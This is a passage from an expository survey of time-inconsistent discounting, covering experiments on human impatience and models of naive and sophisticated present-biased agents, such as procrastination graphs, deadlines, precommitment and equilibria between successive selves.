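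Rubinstein (2003), in *"Economics and Psychology"?*, offers another explanation. People may simplify a choice by ignoring any difference that seems small. Delays of ten and eleven years seem alike, so people choose by the amount of money, but today and a year from now seem different enough that the delay still matters.

To test this idea, Rubinstein randomly gave 456 students one of two questions about payments at least a year and a half away. In one, 55 per cent were willing to wait from June 2004 to June 2005 to receive $607.07 instead of $467.00. In the other, 54 per cent refused to wait one day in June 2005 for an extra 39 cents. Under hyperbolic discounting, a day's delay matters less the further away it is. Anyone who refuses 39 cents to wait a day in June 2005 should therefore refuse 39 cents a day for the preceding year, which comes to $142.35, slightly more than the $140.07 on offer.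 At least 54 per cent should thus have refused the year's delay, but only 45 per cent did. The gap is modest, and different students answered the two questions, but Rubinstein found similar contradictions among students who answered both questions of a pair. In one case, nearly a quarter of 84 students accepted $120 to wait 60 days for a stereo, after refusing $2 for a day's delay two months ahead.

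Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016) review such studies in *Measuring Time Preferences* and likewise conclude that people's choices between sums of money at different dates depend partly on factors other than time preference.

### Asking the same people again

To find out whether people change their minds, researchers have to return and ask the repeat question. Halevy did this with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, who attended weekly tutorials and so could easily collect a payment in any week. Each student chose between $100 at one date and various sums from $99 to $110 a week later. Halevy measured impatience by the smallest later sum for which a student would wait. Students made the near and distant choices on the first day and the repeat choice four weeks later, without seeing their earlier answers. They also made the same choices with a tenth of the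 money. Four students in each class were paid according to their large-sum choices, and the rest according to their small-sum choices.

In the main experiment, a coin toss decided whether a student's distant or repeat choice would count, so students might have matched their two answers to avoid a gamble. Halevy checked this in a second experiment, in which students made the repeat choice after five weeks and did not know in advance what it would involve.

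Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017), in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, asked equivalent questions in farming households in Kwara State, Nigeria. On the first visit, each of 240 people divided ten vouchers between tomorrow and one month from now, and separately between two and three months from now. A voucher was worth 200 naira on the later date and between 100 and 200 on the earlier one, and the most a person could receive was about three days' wages. Two months later the interviewers returned unannounced, showed each person their earlier decision about the second pair of dates, which were now close, and let them revise it.

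The table shows the results, using the $100 payments for Halevy's students.

| Conditions satisfied | Canada, main (117 people) | Canada, second (59) | Nigeria (240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 35.0% | 37.3% | 37.1% |
| Only time consistency | 12.8% | 5.1% | 19.2% |
| Only stationarity | 21.4% | 20.3% | 19.6% |
| Neither of these two | 30.8% | 37.3% | 24.2% |
| Total violating time consistency | 52.1% | 57.6% | 43.8% |

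Many people change their minds, but a test on a single day is a poor way to identify them. It misclassifies everyone in the second and third rows, who make up 34 per cent of the students in the main experiment, 25 per cent in the second, and 39 per cent of the Nigerian participants. In Halevy's main experiment, 25 of the 61 students who violated time consistency had given stationary answers on the first day.

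Hyperbolic discounting predicts that people will satisfy time invariance and shift towards the earlier payment as it comes near. Only 3 of 117 students in the main experiment and 5 of 59 in the second showed exactly this pattern. The test is severe, because a hyperbolic discounter whose answers varied by a dollar from one month to the next would fail it. In Nigeria, about 10 per cent of participants violated both stationarity and time consistency in the direction of present bias, whether or not they satisfied time invariance.

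The totals depend on how large a difference counts as a violation. When Halevy ignores differences of one dollar, the share of students who violate time consistency falls to 40 per cent in the main experiment and 44 per cent in the second. When Janssens and colleagues ignore differences of one voucher, their figure falls to 37 per cent. But many of their participants put all ten vouchers on the same date more than once, which can hide a change in preferences. Among the 100 who did not, 74 per cent violated time consistency.

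Circumstances also change between two visits. Time consistency requires an unchanged ranking only if the person has learned nothing new, and a farmer whose savings have run out since the first visit has a good reason to want money sooner. Janssens and colleagues found evidence of this in a group whose household wealth had fallen by more than 80 per cent and who could not easily borrow. In this group, 47 per cent showed no present bias on the first visit but later shifted towards the earlier payment, compared with 18 per cent of everyone else. In Halevy's main experiment, 37 students moved towards the earlier payment, and about half of them belonged to a small group who refused every offer to wait in at least one of the lists with an immediate payment. Halevy suspects that these students were short of cash. The percentages in the table therefore probably overstate how often people changed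 their minds because of their weights rather than their finances.

The Nigerian study could also have missed some present bias. Its earliest payment came the day after the choice, so it would not detect a bias that applies only to money available the same day.

If hyperbolic discounting were the main cause, most changes of mind should favour the earlier reward. In Nigeria they did: 32 per cent of participants switched to the earlier reward and 12 per cent to the later one. In Halevy's main experiment the split was 37 to 24, which could be due to chance. *Four days later in Cincinnati* reports two further tests. In both, people chose between a smaller, earlier sum and a larger, later one several weeks in advance, then chose again immediately before the earlier sum was due. Shifts towards patience and towards impatience were equally common.

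Averages can hide changes in individuals' time preferences. In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, Meier and Sprenger followed about 1,400 people over two years and found that their choices as a group did not change. This supports time invariance for the group but does not establish it for each member, since people who become more patient can offset those who become less so. Some individuals did give unstable answers.

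All these studies paid people in money. Someone who receives $100 today need not spend it today, so a choice between payments only indirectly measures how they weigh experiences at different dates. Effort is harder to move between days. According to Halevy, an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found that people's decisions about when to do work were inconsistent on average, while their decisions about money were not. Halevy doubts that effort explains the difference, because the participants made their first decisions about work in a laboratory and their later ones online. The lottery that determined which of these decisions would count also gave the earlier and later ones unequal chances. In a follow-up study without this imbalance, the inconsistency was statistically significant only at high interest rates.

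## Agents that do not foresee their change of mind

An agent whose weights shift over time will abandon some of its plans, and how much it loses depends partly on whether it expects to abandon them. A naive agent doesn't expect to, so it plans as if its later selves will follow its present plan. It takes the first step, then makes a new plan with new weights. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, think people are partly naive. Someone who checks into an alcohol clinic expects to be tempted, but many people who fail to quit smoking today predict they will have the willpower tomorrow.

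### Always about to collect

Suppose an agent can collect a single reward whenever it likes. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, then 3/4, 4/5 and so on. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent with a moving window of two steps, the current one and the next. At the first step, it compares 1/2 with 2/3 and waits. At the second step, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It always plans to collect at the next step, so it never receives anything.

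Even an agent with a ten-step window never collects, because it always plans to collect at the last step it counts, and that step moves one step later each time it acts. An agent that discounts exponentially does collect. With γ = 0.9, the discounted reward is 0.5 for collecting at once, 0.6 after one step, 0.608 after two and 0.583 after three, so the agent waits two steps and takes 3/4.

Many game-playing programs use a moving window, but Lattimore and Hutter remark that serious trouble of this kind seems rare in games, presumably because most strategic games don't reward waiting in this way. They offer no measurements, but the explanation is plausible, since an opponent will rarely let a program increase its advantage by waiting.

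*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulation in which a program with hyperbolic weights behaved in much the same way. At every step, the program could take a reward of 4 or make the next of six moves that led to a reward of 1,000. Taking the 4 sent it back to the beginning of the sequence. At one of the eleven hyperbolic settings, the program planned at every step to take the 4 once more and then go for the 1,000, so it never did. After 200 steps it had collected 792, when 33,000 was available. Programs that never planned to go for the 1,000 collected the same amount.

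### Akerlof's parcel

In *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991), the economist George Akerlof described how he put off posting a parcel day after day, always meaning to send it tomorrow. In *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014), Kleinberg and Oren turned this story into a small model, which they simplified in a 2018 version of the paper. The sender must post the parcel within n days. Each day of waiting has a cost of 1, because nobody can use the contents, and sending the parcel has a cost of c in effort. The sender has present bias, so a cost incurred today feels b times its actual size, where b = 1/β.

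On day t, sending the parcel at once has a perceived cost of bc + t. Sending it tomorrow has a perceived cost of c + t + 1. Waiting therefore looks better whenever

(b − 1)c > 1.

The left-hand side is the extra weight the sender gives to the trouble because it falls today, and the right-hand side is the cost of one more day's delay. Neither side depends on the date t, so the sender makes the same comparison every day and waits until the last day.

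A slight bias is enough. Let b = 1.1 and c = 12, with a deadline after 365 days. On the first day, sending the parcel has a perceived cost of 14.2 today and 14 tomorrow. The sender waits, and goes on waiting for a year. The total cost is then 377 instead of 13, although no single day's decision cost more than 1. (In reality the parcel left after a few months, when a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment.)

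The delay depends on naivety. A sender who realised that waiting today meant waiting all year would compare 14.2 with 377 and go to the post office today. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that Akerlof said his main finding rested on the assumption of naivety.

They also show that a naive agent with a slight bias can lose much more when costs are immediate than when rewards are. In their example, someone with β = 1/2 must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. On the first Saturday, missing a film worth 3 seems worse than missing one worth 5 next week, which counts as only 2.5. The same reasoning applies on the next two Saturdays, so this person writes the report on the fourth and misses the best film.

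Now suppose the same person has no report to write, but can see only one of the four films. They plan to wait for the film worth 13, but on the third Saturday they see the one worth 8, because the later film then counts as only 6.5. The loss is limited because a naive agent passes up a reward only for a larger one, and takes a smaller one only if it is worth at least β times the best still to come. The agent therefore always gets at least β times the best reward, or 90 per cent of it if β is 0.9. The loss from putting off an unpleasant task has no such limit, because the agent can repeat a small mistake any number of times.

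### Projects as routes through a graph

Kleinberg and Oren's full model covers any project that consists of separate steps. It represents each stage of progress as a point and each possible action as an arrow from one point to another. Each arrow has a cost, and the arrows never form a loop. At each point, the agent considers every route to the goal, counting the next arrow's cost in full and multiplying all later costs by β. It takes the first step of the route with the lowest perceived cost, then repeats the calculation from the new point. This is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with δ = 1.

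In the first example, β = 1/2 and three routes lead to the goal. The even route and the hard finish share their first step.

| Route | Cost of each step | True total | Perceived cost at the start | Perceived cost after the shared step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard start | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 | – |
| Even | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| Hard finish | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 | 10 |

The agent sets out on the even route. After one step, it compares 8 now and 8 later with 2 now and 16 later, and switches to the hard finish. Its total is 26, the highest of the three, when it could have been 20. The change of mind adds only 2 of the 6 extra units. The total would have been 24 even if the agent had kept to its plan, because present bias had already led it to avoid the hard start.

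Every agent with β between 0 and 2/3 plans to take the even route but ends up on the hard finish. Agents with β above 2/3 choose the hard start and incur a cost of 20, so no agent completes the even route.

### Quitting halfway, and how a deadline can help

So far the agent has had to reach the goal. If it may also give up, the model needs a reward r at the goal. The agent continues as long as the perceived cost of finishing is at most βr, and otherwise quits. For example, suppose a task has two steps, with costs 1 and 4, and a reward of 7. With β = 1/2, the agent values the reward at 3.5. At the start, the perceived cost is 1 + 2 = 3, so it begins. After the first step, the remaining cost of 4 exceeds 3.5, so it quits, having incurred a cost of 1 without getting the reward.

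Kleinberg and Oren's main example is a three-week course in which a student must complete two projects. Her effort in a week is 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing the course is worth 16, which counts as 8 because β is 1/2. The table gives, for each week, the perceived effort of each plan still open to her.

| Projects in weeks 1, 2 and 3 | True cost | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
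|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 9 | 5 | 6 | – |
| 0, 0, 2 | 11 | 6 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 0, 2, 0 | 11 | 6 | 9.5 | – |
| 1, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 0 | 9 | 6.5 | – | – |
| 2, 0, 0 | 11 | 10 | – | – |

In week 1 she takes the week off, planning to do one project in each of the remaining two weeks. In week 2 she prefers to rest again and do both projects in week 3, because she weighs the effort of that plan at 5.5 and the effort of doing one project each week at 6. In week 3 the two projects take 9 units of effort and she values the reward at only 8, so she drops the course after 2 units of effort and no reward.

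The instructor can prevent this by making one project due at the end of week 2. The student still rests in week 1, but in week 2 she can no longer leave both projects until the end. Her best remaining plan has a perceived effort of 6, which is below the perceived reward of 8, so she does one project. In week 3 the other project takes an effort of 4, and she finishes. Her total effort is 9 and her reward is 16. Without the deadline, the instructor would have to raise the reward for passing to at least 18.

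Removing options can never help a time-consistent agent in this model. Such an agent always follows the route with the lowest true cost, because the route that looks best at the start still looks best at every later point. Removing routes can't reduce that lowest cost, so it either changes nothing, raises the agent's cost or makes the agent give up. The naive student doesn't follow the lowest-cost route, so she can gain from losing an option that her later self would misuse.

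The timing of a deadline also matters. *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Albers and Kraft, 2016) gives the example of Alice, who will receive 1 euro for washing the family car. The car gets dirtier every day, so washing it on day i costs i/50, and β is 1/3. Every day she would rather wash it the next day, and on day 50 she gives up. If she must wash it by day 16, she does so on that day, because the cost of 0.32 is just below the reward's perceived value of 0.333. A deadline of day 17 would fail because the cost would then be 0.34. Raising the reward is a poor substitute for an early deadline. If the family allows 100 days, Alice will always wait until the last day, and only a reward of at least 6 euros will then persuade her.

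In *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower*, Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010) found that regular deadlines on a lengthy task neither reduced procrastination nor made people more likely to finish. This is evidence against the idea that breaking up a long task with regular deadlines reliably helps, but it doesn't refute the model, in which badly timed deadlines also fail.

### Plans that the agent needs but never carries out

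Removing the wrong option can leave a naive agent worse off. *Time-inconsistent Planning* (Fomin and Strømme, 2019) describes a student, Bob, who values passing a five-day course at 59. Today's work feels three times as hard to him as it is, and in this version of the model he doesn't discount the reward.

Bob can spread the work evenly, with 6 units of effort on the first day and 10 on each of the other four. On day 1 this plan feels like 18 + 40 = 58 units, so he starts. On day 2 the rest of the plan feels like 30 + 30 = 60, which is more than the course is worth to him. Doing only 6 units that day, followed by 10, 16 and 10, feels like 54, so he switches to that plan. On day 3 he puts off more work, and on the last day he faces 21 units, which feel like 63, so he drops the course.

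If the teacher forbids only the postponement on day 3, Bob finishes at a true cost of 48. If the teacher also forbids the one on day 2, he quits that day. To pass, Bob must also have the option of working evenly. He starts out planning to do so, but does not follow through. If his only option were the plan that he eventually completes, he would never start, because its perceived cost on day 1 is 60.

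Kleinberg and Oren, who discovered this effect in a smaller graph, compare it to learning the violin. Someone may start because they expect to put in the work to become a concert violinist, find that work too hard, and still be glad to have learned to play. Kleinberg and Oren acknowledge that a designer could also use the effect to deceive.

In another of Albers and Kraft's examples, Alice's family does this. Washing the car costs her 1, and cleaning her room afterwards costs 6. The family promises her 10 euros if she does both. At the start, the 10 euros exceed the cost of cleaning the room by 4. She counts that later gain as 4/3, which is more than the cost of washing the car, so washing it seems worthwhile. Once the car is clean, she counts the 10 euros as only 3.33, less than the 6 that cleaning the room costs. She stops, and the family gets a clean car without paying her.

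### How large the loss can grow

A naive agent's loss can be far larger if the parcel's cost rises by a constant percentage each day instead of a constant amount. Suppose that waiting is free but the cost of finishing grows by a factor μ at each step, where μ is less than b. Finishing now costs 1, while finishing at the next step has a perceived cost of βμ, which is less than 1. The agent therefore waits, and does so again at every later step for the same reason. With β = 1/2 and μ = 1.9, ten delays raise the cost 613-fold. If the agent perceives present costs as only 10 per cent larger than they are and μ is 1.09, a hundred delays raise the cost more than 5,000-fold.

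No graph can make the agent do much worse than this. Let d be the true cost of the lowest-cost route from the agent's current point. The agent sees this route as costing at most d, and it takes a step that looks at least as good. So β times the lowest remaining cost after that step is at most d, and the remaining cost itself is at most d/β, or bd. Each step can therefore multiply the lowest cost of finishing by at most b. In a graph with n points, the agent's total cost is at most b^(n−2) times the lowest possible cost. In the example with β = 1/2 and ten delays, the graph has 12 points and the limit is 1,024.

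Kleinberg and Oren also proved that every graph with such an exponentially large loss contains a large version of the parcel problem. This structure, which they call a fan, is a chain of points, each with its own way to the goal, like the days on which Akerlof could have sent the parcel. Sometimes the fan appears only after one merges neighbouring points and ignores some of the arrows.

The proof uses the fact that each step can raise the lowest remaining cost by at most a factor of b. To become huge, that cost must therefore pass through every level on the way, from b times the original cost to b² times and so on. For each level, there is a last point on the agent's path before the remaining cost rises above it. The lowest-cost route from that point to the goal can't rejoin the part of the path that leads up to the huge cost, because all the later points there have a higher remaining cost,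 and returning to an earlier one would make a loop. Each of these points therefore has its own route off the path to the goal, and the points and their routes together form the fan.

Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014) sharpened the result in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*. If a graph contains no fan with a chain of k points, the agent's total cost is at most b^(k−2) times the lowest cost, however large the graph is. With β = 1/2 and no five-point fan, the limit is eight times the lowest cost. They also showed that some graphs reach the limit. A fan doesn't always cause a loss, since the loss depends on the graph's costs, but a designer who avoids large fans rules out the worst losses. Kleinberg and Oren suggest breaking up large fans with intermediate deadlines or subgoals.

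### How few paths different agents take

Agents with different degrees of present bias may take different routes through the same graph. Kleinberg and Oren proved that the number of different routes they take, across all values of β, is at most the number of arrows in the graph. A graph with 20 points can have as many as 262,144 routes from start to goal, but it has at most 190 arrows, so these agents take at most 190 of the routes.

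An agent choosing between several arrows perceives the cost of each as the arrow's own cost plus β times the cost of the cheapest route after it. Plotted against β, this perceived cost is a straight line, and each arrow's line is the lowest over at most one range of β. As β rises from 0 to 1, once agents stop choosing an arrow at a given point, they therefore never choose it there again. Each time the route changes, agents permanently stop using at least one arrow. By contrast, raising the discount factor γ can bring back a policy that had stopped being optimal.

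The graph in the three-route example has eight arrows, so the limit is eight, but agents follow only two routes. A designer therefore has a manageable number of outcomes to check, even if the population includes every possible degree of bias.

### The difficulty of designing good incentives

A computer can easily check whether a naive agent will finish a given project by following the agent's choices. Deciding which options to remove so that the agent finishes is much harder. Tang and colleagues, and independently Albers and Kraft, proved that deciding whether any set of removals will get the agent to the goal is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

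A designer might settle for a reward not much larger than the smallest one that could work with the right removals. Albers and Kraft found an algorithm that comes within a factor of 1 + √n of this minimum, where n is the number of points. They also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of √n/4 or better unless P = NP. A designer who can make options more costly as well as remove them can get within a factor of 2, according to the 2018 version of Kleinberg and Oren's paper.

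Placing rewards along the way is no easier. Tang and colleagues showed that finding the smallest total reward is NP-hard. Albers and Kraft counted only the rewards that the agent collects, and found that it is NP-complete even to decide whether the designer can get the agent to the goal without handing over any reward, as Alice's family did.

Simple projects can also be hard to design. Fomin and Strømme give a fast method for finding the best single route, with every alternative removed. But the problem becomes NP-complete if the designer may leave even one point where the agent has a choice. Their proof relies on costs that differ enormously. When the costs are whole numbers of moderate size and the number of choice points is fixed, an algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time.

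In *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026), Belova, Dementiev and colleagues study a supervisor who needs the agent to complete required tasks on the way to its goal, and who can add options as well as remove them. They prove that finding the fewest changes is NP-hard even for graphs that are close to trees. The problem becomes manageable when the routes to the goal also have few different total costs.

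A designer can get more people to finish a task by dividing it into steps. Kleinberg and Oren consider a task with cost c and reward r, and a population in which every β from 0 to 1 is equally common. If the designer divides the task into k steps in the best way, the share of people who finish is (1 − c/r)^(1/k). For a task with a cost of 75 and a reward of 100, 25 per cent finish if it has one step, 50 per cent if it has two and 71 per cent if it has four. The best two-step division has a first step that costs 25 and a second that costs 50. The first step has to be smaller because people deciding whether to start also consider the work that follows. With this division, everyone who starts the task finishes it, so nobody wastes effort.

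## Agents that foresee their change of mind

A sophisticated agent has the same shifting weights as a naive one, but it correctly predicts its later choices and plans around them. Economists model it as a series of selves, one for each step, who weigh the same future rewards differently. Each self controls only the action at its own step, so the present self treats the later ones as other players in a game. It works out what they will do and chooses the action that leads to the best result given their choices. Economists call this consistent planning.

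### Reasoning backward from the last choice

In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can take a reward of 4 and stop, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at the second step, or take 1 at the second step and 3 at the third. The agent's first self weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2, while its second self weights rewards at the two remaining steps by 3 and 1.

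| Path | Rewards | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| Go on, then take the 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Go on, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent goes on because it expects to follow the path worth 9. Its second self then takes the 3, so the first self ends up with 5 instead. A sophisticated agent considers the second choice first. It predicts that its second self will prefer 9 to 6, so going on would lead to 5, and it stops at once for 8. Foresight gets the agent 8 instead of 5 here, but the conflict remains because the second self still wouldn't follow the path worth 9.

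In a longer problem, the agent works out what its last self would do in every situation, then what the self before that would do, and so on back to the present. The resulting policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that in every situation, no self can get a result it values more under its own weights by changing only its own action.

### When there is no last choice

An agent that might go on forever has no last self from which to start. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists if the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, rewards are bounded, and whatever remains after a late enough date is worth almost nothing. The proof has three steps:

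1. Cut the problem off at some date by setting all later rewards to zero. There is now a last self, so backward reasoning finds an equilibrium. Do this for every possible cut-off date.
2. This gives an endless list of policies but only finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many policies on the list share the same one. Keep those. Infinitely many of them also agree about the second step, and so on. Continuing in this way defines a single policy that matches, for as many steps as one likes, an equilibrium with a very late cut-off.
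3. Suppose some self could gain by departing from this policy. Choose a cut-off so late that everything after it is worth far less than the gain. The self would then also gain by departing from the matching equilibrium, which is impossible.

An agent with an infinite horizon has no last self from which to reason backward. Wei and Yong (2025), in *A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon*, address this by assuming that the agent discounts exponentially after a long enough time. The far future is then an ordinary planning problem, and the agent can reason backward from the start of that period.

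The existence theorem doesn't guarantee a unique equilibrium. The agent described earlier, with a two-step window and a prize that grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4, never collects if it is naive but has two equilibria if it is sophisticated. A sophisticated agent waits if it expects its next self to collect, because the next prize is larger. If it expects its next self to wait, it collects now, because any later prize lies outside its window. Collecting and waiting selves must therefore alternate. In one equilibrium, the odd-numbered selves collect, so the agent gets 1/2 at the first step. In the other, the even-numbered selves collect, so it gets 2/3 at the second.

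The first self prefers the second equilibrium and can try to bring it about by waiting, but this works only if the second self also expects the third to wait. Lattimore and Hutter remark that there has been surprisingly little study of how the selves would settle on one equilibrium, and they see this as another reason to choose time-consistent weights.

An end date determines when the agent collects, but arbitrarily, since moving a distant end date by one step can change what the agent does now. If the last chance to collect comes at step 100, the self at that step collects, the one before waits, and earlier selves alternate in the same way, so the agent waits at step 1 and collects 2/3 at step 2. If the last chance comes at step 101, the agent collects 1/2 at step 1.

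### Behaviour that no single set of weights produces

Lattimore and Hutter prove that consistent planning cannot, in general, be reproduced by ordinary maximisation with different weights. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent either to the original three-path problem or to a variant in which the tempting second-step reward is 1 instead of 3. In the variant, the second self values the tempting reward at 3 and waiting at 6, so it waits. The first self can therefore safely continue towards the path worth 9, whereas in the original problem it stops for 8.

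An agent that maximises a single discounted sum can't make both choices. Both problems include the option of stopping and the path with rewards of 1, 1 and 3, so the agent must rank these two options the same way in each. It could make both choices only if its weights gave the two options equal value, and lowering the 4 to 3.9 in the original problem rules that out.

The sophisticated agent's choice depends on the size of a reward it doesn't want. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that such an agent can also choose an option that is worse in every respect than another one available. Suppose someone with β = 1/2 must go to exactly one of three parties, held on successive nights. The first brings no pleasure and 1 in later harm, the second brings 5 in pleasure and 8 in later harm, and the third brings 1 in pleasure and no harm. On the second night, the second party will seem worth 5 − 4 = 1 and the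 third only 0.5, so anyone who skips the first party will go to the second. On the first night, the second party seems worth −1.5 and the first −0.5. The sophisticated agent therefore goes to the first party, although the third would bring more pleasure and less harm.

### From Strotz to Laibson

Strotz distinguished people who recognise their inconsistency from those who don't, but his account of the first group was flawed. He proposed replacing the person's discount function with an exponential one, as Jin and Yang (2026) recount in *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency*. In 1968 Robert Pollak corrected the analysis by dividing time into periods, solving the problem backward from the last one, and then making the periods ever shorter. In 1973 Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari reformulated the solution as an equilibrium among the person's successive selves.

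Laibson brought this game into applied economics in 1997 with a model of a consumer who has quasi-hyperbolic weights and foresees their effects. He called it standard practice to model a consumer as a sequence of selves, citing Pollak, Peleg and Yaari, and a later paper by Steven Goldman. Tyson objects that those papers were attempts to repair Strotz's theory and did not address whether real savers are sophisticated.

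As evidence of foresight, Laibson pointed out that people hold much of their wealth in forms that are hard to spend, such as houses, businesses and pensions. He argued that they do so partly to restrain themselves. But he conceded that people also buy houses to live in, and Tyson suggests that employers and governments may have designed pension schemes to influence savers who would not have restrained themselves. Large holdings of such assets are therefore only weak evidence of foresight.

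### What precommitment is worth

Precommitment means removing or penalising a later option in advance. To do this, an agent should give up at most the difference in value, by its present weights, between the plan it could secure and what its later selves would otherwise do. In the three-path example, the first self can get a value of 8 without precommitment and 9 if it can bind the second self. Because it gives current rewards a weight of 2, it should give up at most 0.5 of current reward to gain the extra 1. If it couldn't stop at once for a reward of 4, it would get a value of only 5 without precommitment, so it should give up at most 2. A naive agent would give up nothing in either case, because it already expects to get 9.

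Similarly, a year before the sale, the orchard owner with present bias values keeping the trees 2.7 more than selling them, so the owner should pay up to 2.7 for a contract that prevents the sale. The contract only needs to set a penalty of more than 1.3 for selling, because on the day of the sale the owner values selling only 1.3 more than keeping the trees. The owner will then keep the trees and never have to pay the penalty. But on that day the owner would also pay up to 1.3 to get out of the contract, so it is useless if the other party will cancel it for less.

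### Costs now and rewards now

Consistent planning keeps an agent from relying on a plan that its later selves won't follow. It doesn't reduce the present bias, and it can make the results worse. O'Donoghue and Rabin show this with β = 1/2 and the four Saturday films, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. The table gives the value of the film that each person misses or sees.

| Task | No bias | Naive | Sophisticated |
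|---|---|---|---|
| Write a report, missing one film | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| See only one film | 13 | 8 | 3 |

The sophisticated report-writer knows that on the third Saturday they would put the report off again and miss the best film. On the second Saturday, they therefore write the report, because missing that day's film, worth 5, is better than missing the best film, which they discount to 6.5. On the first Saturday, they foresee this and put the report off, knowing the delay will last only a week.

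With a single ticket, the same foresight leads the sophisticated viewer to see the worst film. They know that on the third Saturday they would give in, like the naive viewer, and see the film worth 8. On the second Saturday that film would count as only 4, so they would choose the one worth 5. On the first Saturday the film worth 5 counts as only 2.5, so they see the one worth 3. The best film is worth 6.5 to them even on the first Saturday, so they would give up as much as 3.5 in value to commit to seeing it.

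Jin and Yang break this kind of unwinding into levels of foresight. A naive viewer stops at the third film. A viewer who foresees this treats the third Saturday as the last and stops at the second film, and a viewer who foresees that too stops at the first. Jin and Yang define the sophisticated solution by repeating this reasoning until the plan stops changing. Their definition needs no last date, and it avoids the erratic changes that backward induction can produce when the end date moves. They prove that this process works for discount functions with declining impatience, such as the hyperbolic one.

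However, under their definition an agent waits whenever some later date looks better than stopping now, even if its later selves would not choose that date. For the two-step agent the next step always looks better, so it never collects, just like its naive counterpart.

Foresight can also make someone act too early when costs are immediate. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper is worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 if written on either other day, and the sports they would miss on the three days are worth 3, 8 and 13 respectively. Saturday is best overall, with a net value of 10. With β = 1/2, a naive person keeps postponing the paper until Sunday, for a net value of 5. A sophisticated person foresees that on Saturday they would postpone it to Sunday, so they write it on Friday, for a net value of 9.

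Having to repeat an activity can change which agent does better. Suppose someone has one ticket for three shows worth 6, 11 and 21. With the same bias, the sophisticated person sees the first show and the naive person sees the second. If they must use two tickets, one per show, the naive person sees the first two shows, for a total of 17. The sophisticated person realises that using a ticket on the first show would lead them to use the other on the second, so they skip the first. The second ticket then serves as a commitment device, because they must see both remaining shows, for a total of 32.

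### Foresight in larger projects

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) applies the graph model of projects to agents with foresight. When every step takes effort, a sophisticated agent's total effort is at most 1/β times the lowest possible. A naive agent's total can grow exponentially with the number of points in the graph.

The proof works backward from the goal. Suppose that from every later point, the agent's total cost is at most b times the lowest possible. If the agent takes the first step of the lowest-cost route, it counts that step at b times its cost and expects its later selves to incur at most b times the lowest remaining cost. The perceived total is therefore at most b times the cost of the whole route. The agent chooses a step whose perceived total is no higher, and the true total never exceeds the perceived one,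 so the limit also holds from the current point.

Despite this limit, the sophisticated agent can still do worse than the naive one. Suppose b = 2 and an agent can either spend 10 now and then finish at the next step for 1 or the step after for 1.9, or do nothing now and spend 21.8 later. The naive agent expects to finish for 1, so it compares 20 + 1 with 21.8 and starts. It then delays the final step, and its total is 11.9. The sophisticated agent foresees the delay, so it compares 20 + 1.9 with 21.8, does nothing now and spends 21.8 later. It predicts its own behaviour more accurately, but it still counts the first 10 as 20, so the extra 0.9 is enough to make it choose the much worse option.

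The limit also depends on the agent knowing how biased it is. Suppose the cost of finishing a task rises by 90 per cent at each step and b is 2. An agent that believes its b is 1.8 expects its next self to finish, since 1.8 is less than 1.9. It therefore waits, and each later self does the same. After ten delays the cost is 613 times the original, just as for a naive agent. An agent that overestimates its bias is much safer, since its cost is at most its believed b times the lowest possible cost. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that most people underestimate their bias.

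When the agent collects rewards instead, the comparison is reversed. A naive agent always gets at least a fraction β of the best possible total, while a sophisticated one may get an exponentially small fraction. Suppose β is 1/2 and a single reward starts at 1 and grows by 90 per cent at each of ten steps, to 613. The naive agent waits until the next-to-last step and takes 323. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would stop there, reasons backward as in the ticket example, and takes the reward of 1 at the start.

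A small commitment can prevent this. If the final reward were 646 instead of 613, the next-to-last self would wait, and so would all the earlier selves. The first self values 646 at the end as 323 now, so it would give up as much as 322 now to add 33 to the last reward. Forbidding the agent to collect at the next-to-last step would also work.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in any graph with n points, adding shortcuts that carry no reward can guarantee the agent at least 1/(bn) of the best total. Removing options gives a weaker guarantee, since removing at most 2/k of the arrows, for any k above 2, ensures at least 1/n^k of the best total. With b = 2 and a tenth of the arrows removed, this second guarantee improves on a worst case of 1/2^n only in graphs with more than about 140 points.

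A sophisticated agent that is free to give up never starts a project it will later abandon, but a larger reward can stop it from starting one it would otherwise finish. Suppose b is 2, so that immediate costs feel doubled. The first step costs 3, after which the agent can finish at once for 3 or a step later for 5. With a reward of 9, the last self would not finish, because a cost of 5 would feel like 10. The middle self therefore finishes for 3, and the first self starts because it perceives a total cost of 6 + 3 = 9. With a reward of 10, the last self would finish, so the middle self would leave the work to it. The first self then perceives a total cost of 6 + 5 = 11 and doesn't start. With a reward of 11, the agent does start, but finishes by the route that costs 5.

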